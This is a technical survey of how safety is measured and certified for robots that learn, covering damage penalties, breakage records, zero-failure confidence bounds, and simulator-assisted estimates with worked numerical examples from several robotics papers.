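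In reinforcement learning, subtracting lost health from the reward raised safe completion from 13% to 33% for shelving a cereal box, from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, and from almost zero to over 80% for placing a plate. Without the penalty, the robot learned to drop the plate because that was the quickest way to bring it closer to the target. These experiments used the same formula for the penalty and the test score, so they show that policies can learn to satisfy the formula but don't test whether it matches real breakage.

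Balaji and colleagues also tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model, without extra training on the tasks. Here are five of the eight.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a cabinet door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

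In the last task, every completed attempt was safe, yet average health was only 29, so the damage must have come from failed attempts. A measure of safe completion alone would miss how destructive those failures were. The low scores for doors and stoves may also partly reflect strict thresholds, since a robot can't open a door without applying force. (The paper reports 30 episodes per task, but every percentage for GR00T is a multiple of 4, which fits 25.)

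The real-robot test compared two policies on a Franka arm. One was trained on demonstrations collected without health bars, and the other on the full set of demonstrations with the harmful ones removed. Each policy had 10 trials on each of two tasks, shelving a cereal box and pouring water near a laptop.

| Outcome | No health information | Harmful demonstrations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
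| Completed safely | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Unsafe behaviour | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The unsafe rate fell from 75% to 15%. The paper calls this a 60% reduction, but it is a drop of 60 percentage points, or 80% in relative terms. The drop is large enough to suggest that training on the simulated score improved real behaviour on these two tasks.

The simulation's health score has no direct equivalent on hardware, so the researchers recorded visible events such as toppling a fragile object or spilling water on the laptop. A toppled bottle counted whether or not it broke. The hardware test didn't assess damage to the arm, and the paper doesn't compare the health lost in simulation with the cost of a real accident, so the hardware results don't validate the score as a measure of damage.

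### Weighting violations by severity

A simpler measure multiplies the chance of a violation by the harm it could do. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, used this idea to move a policy from simulation to a real PR2 arm. The task was to swirl a cup without tilting it far enough to spill. They assumed that damage happens only during violations and that the greatest possible damage is proportional to the limit on motor torque. If $p$ is the share of time steps in violation and $T$ is the torque limit, the arm must keep

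$$p\,T\le D,$$

where $D$ is the tolerated expected damage. In simulation, with $D=0.5$, the arm could be in violation all the time at a limit of 0.1 newton-metres, but only 16.7% of the time at 3 newton-metres. The robot therefore starts weak and gains strength as it becomes safer.

Any update can make a policy less safe, so the algorithm adds an allowance to the measured $p$ before it sets the next torque limit. The learning method restricts how far the policy can change in one update. With the fine-tuning settings, at most about 12.6% of the probability over actions can shift, and the algorithm adds all of this to $p$ because all of it could be unsafe. It adds a further allowance for the effect of changing the torque limit itself. If the arm was in violation for 20% of the last batch, the algorithm uses a value of at least 32.6% and allows a torque of at most $0.5/0.326\approx1.5$ newton-metres.

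On the real PR2, friction forced Held and colleagues to start with a torque limit of 1.8 newton-metres, which was above $D$, set to 1.3. The method normally starts with a limit below $D$, so that even constant violations would be tolerable. The higher limit was safe only if the arm was in violation less than 72% of the time. In three runs, the calculated damage stayed below $D$.

They also filled the cup with almonds and counted how many fell out in 8.3 minutes. Over five repeats, their method spilled an average of 7.8 almonds, compared with 18.2 for a policy without torque limits. This measures physical consequences, but it doesn't test the assumption that damage is proportional to torque. If damage grew with the square of the torque, tripling the limit would require cutting the violation rate to one-ninth instead of one-third.

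Household benchmarks can weight events by their consequences instead. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against treating all contact as unsafe, because a robot may have to touch a table or push something aside. In simulation, they withdraw credit for a sub-goal if the robot drops a fragile object or leaves a container tilted by more than 30°. An extended score adds a point for each supporting object, such as a chopping board, that doesn't fall or move more than 10 centimetres.

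The extended score rewards inaction. On a cabbage-cooking task, the winning policy from a 2025 competition completed no sub-goals but scored 0.389, because some supporting objects stayed in place. A robot that never moved would have scored 0.556. Violations can also leave the score unchanged if the sub-goal fails. The runner-up averaged 4.8 violations involving target objects per attempt at cooking bacon, yet its task score was 0.057 with or without the safety penalty. Each penalty is all-or-nothing, so a smashed plate counts the same as a badly tilted kettle.

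### Records of broken parts

In *ROBEL*, Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019) published a count of broken parts. They built two cheap robots for learning on hardware, a three-fingered hand with nine motors for $3,500 and a four-legged robot with twelve motors for $4,200. The usage figures cover twelve months at two sites, but they are approximate and include the development period, when the robots were less reliable.

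| | Site A | Site B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hours | 9,000 | 5,000 | 14,000 |
| Motors bought | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| Motors broken | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| Training hours per broken motor | 474 | 500 | 483 |
| Broken motors as a share of those bought | 13% | 25% | 15% |

The sites have almost the same failure rate per training hour, but site B's failure rate per motor bought is twice as high. Hours are the better denominator because some of the motors bought may be spares that never ran.

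Ahn and colleagues also report that vibration from repeated impacts loosened screws. They don't give repair hours or the cost of replacement motors. Their software counts joints that come close to a position limit or exceed a speed or current limit, and policies that solved the task still had many such violations. The breakage figures aren't linked to these counts, so they can't show whether violations made a motor more likely to fail.

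*Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) records 38 falls of a light two-legged robot on surfaces including concrete and unpaved roads. The hardware failed only twice, or once for every 19 falls, and the researchers blame loose screws and glue. After most falls, the robot was walking again within 3 to 5 seconds. A heavier robot could do much worse. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) repeats a report that one team's Atlas humanoid had a mean time between failures of "hours or, at most, days".

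### What a damage log should contain

Neither the surgical-robot trials of Recovery RL nor the H1 filter trials came with a list of repairs. A log that connects violations to damage would need at least these entries:

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Operating hours, including tuning and offline data collection | Gives a common denominator |
| The active controller, or the blend's weight, at each event | Separates errors of the learned policy from errors of the safe policy |
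| Impact speed, peak force or motor current, and the part hit | Measures severity |
| Violations in the seconds before each event | Tests whether violations predict damage |
| Age of each part, with regular checks of play and friction | Detects wear before a part breaks |
| Parts replaced, labour hours, downtime and cost | Measures the harm to the robot |
| Objects damaged and protective shutdowns | Covers harm that needs no robot repair |

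Harmless contacts need entries too, because the chance that a contact causes damage can't be estimated from the damaging ones alone. With both on record, the expected cost per hour is

$$\sum_j r_j\,q_j\,c_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the hourly rate of events in severity class $j$, $q_j$ is the share that cause damage, and $c_j$ is the average cost when they do.

Suppose a robot makes ten gentle contacts an hour, and one in 10,000 of them causes $200 of damage. It also makes one hard contact every ten hours, and one in 20 of those breaks a $1,500 gearbox. The gentle contacts cost an average of $0.20 an hour and the hard ones $7.50, so 1% of the contacts cause 97% of the expected cost. If the gearbox would wear out after 500 hours without any hard contacts, wear adds another $3 an hour, even when the violation count is zero.

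## How many real trials a safety claim needs

An estimate of expected damage needs a rate for each kind of event, and the most expensive events may not have happened yet. A robot that made no hard contact in 30 trials doesn't have a hard-contact rate of zero. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

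$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$ for large $n$. A robot with a failure rate above this bound would have less than a 5% chance of no failures in $n$ trials.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
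| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Evaluations of robot manipulation often have only 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). At two minutes per trial, including the reset, 2,995 trials would take about 100 hours. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473, and may also require repairs. Even a robot with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials, so it could easily fail to establish the 1% bound on the first attempt.

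The bound applies only to the conditions in the trials. ManiGuard had no violations in simulated Clutter, which gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the violation rate in the simulator, but almost a third of the Clutter trials on the real arm had a violation.

Using the results to decide when to stop testing can also invalidate a bound. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, warn of this problem with standard methods that assume a fixed number of trials. The zero-failure bound remains valid if a team stops early, but not if the team restarts and leaves out earlier failures. Suppose a team tests a robot with a 9.5% failure rate in batches of 30 trials and discards any batch with a failure. Each batch has a 5% chance of having no failures, so the team has a 40% chance of getting at least one failure-free batch to report within ten batches.

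### Trials during learning

A learning robot runs a slightly different controller in each trial. If trial $t$ fails with probability $p_t$, the chance of a clean run of $n$ trials is the product of all the $(1-p_t)$, which is at most $(1-\bar p)^n$, where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_t$. If the sequence of controllers were fixed in advance, the bound would still hold for the average failure rate during learning, but not for the final policy. Suppose the first 29 controllers never fail and the thirtieth, which the engineer keeps, fails half the time. The average failure rate is then under 2%, and the run has a 50% chance of being clean.

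In practice the sequence isn't fixed, because each result affects the next update. Some blends also reduce the safe policy's weight when the robot does well, so a run of trials without failures makes the controller riskier.

Trials can depend on each other even when the policy stays the same. A slippery floor or a weak battery may affect every trial that day. In the extreme case, where all trials on the same day have the same outcome, 30 trials over three days provide only three independent results, and the upper bound is 63% instead of 9.5%.

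The usual remedy is to freeze the policy after learning and count only the trials that follow. Every later update restarts the count, so establishing a 1% bound for each of ten updates would take 2,990 trials without a failure.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but their average may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct it with a small number of real trials. They run the policy in $n$ real scenes and in a simulated copy of each, and then in $N$ further simulated scenes. If $Y_i$ is the real result in scene $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, the corrected estimate is

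$$\hat\mu = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The first term is the failure rate in simulation, and the second is the simulator's average error in the paired scenes. Suppose a policy fails in 4% of 2,000 simulated scenes. In 60 paired scenes, it fails six times on the robot (10%) and three times in simulation (5%). The corrected failure rate is $4\%+(10\%-5\%)=9\%$.

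Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply every simulated result by a factor $\beta$, so that a poor simulator has less influence. Let $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, and $\rho$ their correlation across the paired trials. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac1n\left(\sigma_Y^2-2\beta\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f+\beta^2\sigma_f^2\right)+\frac{\beta^2\sigma_f^2}{N}.$$

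Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives $\beta=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

Without a simulator, the variance would be $\sigma_Y^2/n$. As $N$ grows, $N/(N+n)$ approaches 1, so simulation can reduce the variance by at most a fraction $\rho^2$. The maximum reduction is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and 81% for a correlation of 0.9. Because variance is proportional to $1/n$, the number of real trials needed to reach a given variance falls by roughly the same percentages.

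With $\beta=1$, as in the method of Badithela and colleagues, adding simulation can make the estimate less precise than using real trials alone. If the real and simulated results have the same variance $\sigma_Y^2$, their difference has variance $2(1-\rho)\sigma_Y^2$, which is smaller than $\sigma_Y^2$ only if their correlation $\rho$ is above 0.5.

This $\rho$ is the correlation between individual simulated and real trials of one policy. The correlation of 0.09 between ManiGuard's simulated and real violation rates is calculated from averages across policies and scenes, so it shouldn't be used in the formula. The two kinds of correlation can differ greatly. Suppose one policy succeeds 20% of the time and another 80%, both in simulation and on hardware. The averages then match perfectly, but if each policy's trial outcomes in simulation are independent of those on hardware, the per-trial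 correlation for each policy is zero.

### Measured savings

Badithela and colleagues tested their method on a Franka arm that picked up toy kitchen items and put them on a plate or into a box. They made a 3D model of each item from a photograph and copied the table, cameras and background into the simulator. To raise the correlation between simulated and real results, they used the same random seed in simulation and on hardware, and averaged 20 simulated attempts from positions within a 2-centimetre square around the real one. The table shows the results from 60 paired evaluations. For the diffusion policy, which had learned only to move a tomato, each evaluation used the average of five real attempts.

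| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, the squared correlation would allow a saving of 49%. The actual saving is smaller, probably because the researchers used confidence intervals that are valid for small samples, and these must allow for the wider range of possible differences.

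The last row is the most relevant to safety. The policy's average score was 0.98 out of 1, so failures were rare, and the simulator couldn't predict them. But the scores measure only how well the arm grasped and placed the object, so none of the reductions in real trials apply directly to safety violations.

The method also assumes that the extra simulated scenes come from the same population as the real ones. For π0 with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 in the paired scenes and 0.77 in the extra ones, which contained objects from a different collection. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, below the real average of 0.83, possibly because the extra objects were harder to handle.

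Luo and colleagues measured how closely a real four-legged robot followed 200 speed commands, and added 400 simulated runs. The per-trial correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and simulation reduced the variance by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the 200 pairs of real and simulated trials to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. The correlation rose to 0.62, and the variance fell by 6%. They write that achieving this without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but that figure appears to leave out the 50 training pairs. If all 200 pairs are counted, the gain is equivalent to about 6% more tests.

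Luo and colleagues reduced variance the most in driving, where a simulator that reconstructed recorded scenes had correlations above 0.9. It cut the variance of the average distance to the nearest vehicle by up to 82.9%. They note that an average doesn't capture rare, severe outcomes.

### Why rare failures still need real trials

Chen and Weng use simulators without matching scenes one by one. Their method tests every possible failure rate $\mu$ by betting against it. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake $\lambda$ before each real trial. The trial multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda(y-\mu)$, where $y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If $\mu$ is the true rate, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out any $\mu$ against which the wealth reaches 20, and the tester may stop at any time.

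Simulators only help choose the stakes, and those that predicted earlier real results well have more influence. Bad simulators lead to poor bets and wide intervals, but the guarantee still holds. In experiments with synthetic data and real robots, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of competing methods, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

This reduction in trials can't extend to a record without failures, where even perfect bets only reproduce the zero-failure bound. The largest possible bet on a clean trial is $\lambda=-1/(1-\mu)$, which multiplies the wealth by $1/(1-\mu)$. After $n$ clean trials, the wealth is $(1-\mu)^{-n}$, which reaches 20 exactly when $(1-\mu)^n=0.05$.

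Paired correction has the same limit. If the simulator and the robot agree in all 60 paired trials, they could still disagree in up to 4.9% of scenes, and every disagreement could be a real failure that the simulator misses. More generally, a method that is valid for any simulator must also be valid for one that always predicts safety. Until the real robot fails, that useless simulator is indistinguishable from an excellent one. Without assumptions about the simulator, a 0.1% bound still needs 2,995 real trials without a failure.

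Testing the safe policy in dangerous states can reduce this number. If violations occur only in such states, an engineer could support a bound of 0.1% by showing that at most 5% of trials reach one and that the safe policy fails in at most 2% of those, each with 97.5% confidence. That would take 72 ordinary trials that never reach a dangerous state and 183 trials staged in dangerous states without a violation, 255 in total. The staged states would have to be as difficult as those the learned policy reaches on its own.

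### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes Dejavu, a method that requires a new policy to pass a test before any real trials. Dejavu starts with a baseline policy that already works safely in the production environment, where the robot does its job. An algorithm trains a candidate policy in simulation and then freezes it. While the baseline keeps running, Dejavu estimates the candidate's cost from the baseline's recorded trajectories.

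The estimate gives more weight to actions that the candidate would choose more often. Suppose that the baseline brakes 80% of the time, at a cost of 0.1, and accelerates 20% of the time, at a cost of 1. The candidate would brake 60% of the time and accelerate 40%. Braking then gets a weight of $0.6/0.8=0.75$, and accelerating gets $0.4/0.2=2$. The weighted average of the baseline's costs is

$$0.8\times0.75\times0.1+0.2\times2\times1=0.46,$$

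which is what the candidate would cost if it acted. The baseline has to try every action that the candidate might take. A safe controller that always gives the same command in the same state can't provide such data, for the same reason that importance weighting failed with SafeExplorer's deterministic recovery policy.

The weights of successive actions multiply over a trajectory, so their product can become very large. Dejavu caps the product at about 2.7 and penalises candidates for differing too much from the baseline. It then uses the betting method to compute an upper bound on the candidate's expected discounted cost. If the bound is within the cost limit $\ell$, the candidate becomes the new baseline, and data collection starts again. If the candidate fails, the same data can be used to test the next candidate, provided that nobody used them to train or choose that candidate.

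Repeated tests create more chances for an unsafe policy to pass by luck. Dejavu therefore divides a total error probability of 7.5% among all future tests, starting with shares of $1/2$, $1/6$ and $1/12$. When a test succeeds, its share is carried over to later tests. With another 2.5% for the initial policy, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most 10%.

The number of trajectories needed depends on the slack, which is roughly the cost limit minus the candidate's true cost. An unsafe candidate has negative slack, so it can pass only by statistical error, however much data is collected. When costs vary a lot between trajectories, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the slack, so halving the slack quadruples it. Simulation quality affects this number only through its effect on the slack. If a candidate meets a simulated limit of 3 and the simulator understates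 costs by at most 1.5, its true cost is at most 4.5. With a real limit of 5, the slack is then at least 0.5.

In the published settings for the HalfCheetah task, the cost limit is 5, but the capped weights allow a single trajectory to score up to 272. By the paper's lower bound, a candidate with a true cost of 1 needs at least 530 trajectories on average to pass the first test. One with a true cost of 3 needs at least 1,060, which is more than the 1,024 a test may collect.

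### Dejavu against HCPI and SPiDR

Tangri and Calliess compared four methods on three tasks, with 20 runs each. HCPI (high-confidence policy improvement) also tests candidates on the baseline's data, but it fixes the amount of data in advance, and its overall chance of error grows with the number of tests. SPiDR trains in simulators with varied physics and penalises the policy for visiting states where the simulators' predictions differ. It deploys each new policy without testing it first. The fourth method, CPO, learns directly in the production environment.

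| Method | Deployed policies stayed within the limit | Reward | Production steps, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Met its guarantee | Highest of the three safer methods | 9.57 million |
| HCPI | Yes | Hardly improved | 9.86 million |
| SPiDR | Yes | Below Dejavu | 0 |
| CPO | Often exceeded it | Highest overall | 10 million |

The paper plots rewards and costs as curves and gives no table of scores. HCPI's lack of progress may be due as much to its candidates as to its test. HCPI built each candidate from 64 production episodes, while Dejavu's candidates each trained for 4.1 million simulated steps. SPiDR's zero leaves out the data the researchers used to tune its penalty, which came from checking policies in three production environments per task.

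Twenty runs are too few to confirm the 10% guarantee. Even if none had deployed an unsafe policy, the zero-failure bound would be 13.9%. The theory also assumes that the cap on the weights never takes effect, but in HalfCheetah it removed about 20% of the total weight on average. Removing weight makes candidates look safer than they are. If the cap removed 20% at every step, the test could understate the cost by up to 20, four times the limit. The true understatement is lower because the cap removes less in the early steps, which count most, but the paper doesn't report its size.

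"Safe" also has a narrow meaning here. A HalfCheetah policy incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. A policy that obeyed the limit for 299 steps and broke it on the remaining 701 would still have a total cost below 5.

The production environment was itself a simulator with altered settings. In HalfCheetah, the robot's motors were 10% to 30% stronger than in the training simulator and its body was up to 10% lighter. The point robot's task also had a delay of one step, and the third task was a walk across a four-by-four grid of ice. The experiments therefore test whether Dejavu can handle a wrong physics model, but not whether its other assumptions hold on hardware. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that the trajectories must be independent and the robot's dynamics must not change. At 50 steps a second, 9.57 million steps would take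 53 hours, long enough for wear to change the robot. Both simulators use the same state and cost signals, so the experiments don't cover errors in cameras or contact sensors.

### SafeAPT's trials on a real arm

An earlier method, *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022), used far fewer trials by relying more on the simulator and testing new policies on the robot itself. A Kuka arm hit an ice-hockey puck across a whiteboard towards a target, and a trial counted as a violation if the puck came within 10 centimetres of the edge of the permitted area.

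They first built a collection of striking motions in simulation, with a range of friction values, and recorded each motion's worst safety score. These scores were the starting point for a statistical model of safety on the real table. After each real shot, they updated the model's prediction $m$ and uncertainty $\sigma$ for every motion. The robot could try a motion only if $m-\kappa\sigma$ was above the safety limit. With $\kappa=2$, the chance of a violation would be at most 2.3% per shot if the model's predictions and uncertainties were right.

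The table gives average violations per experiment, over 15 simulated experiments of 20 shots and eight real ones of up to 15 shots.

| Method | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.07 | 0 |
| Without updates to the safety model | 15.73 | 4.4 |
| With only one simulated friction value | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| Constrained search without the collection of motions | 1.27 | 0.72 |

The second row shows that without the real updates, the robot kept choosing motions that were safe only in simulation. The last two methods ranked in the opposite order on hardware, so an engineer choosing between them from the simulated results would have picked the wrong one.

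SafeAPT's eight experiments contain at most 120 real shots, none of which caused a violation. If the shots were independent trials of one policy, the upper bound on the chance of a violation per shot would be 2.5%. But the robot chose each shot based on the previous ones, so a whole experiment is a better unit. With no violations in eight experiments, the upper bound on the chance of a violation in another experiment on the same table is 31%.
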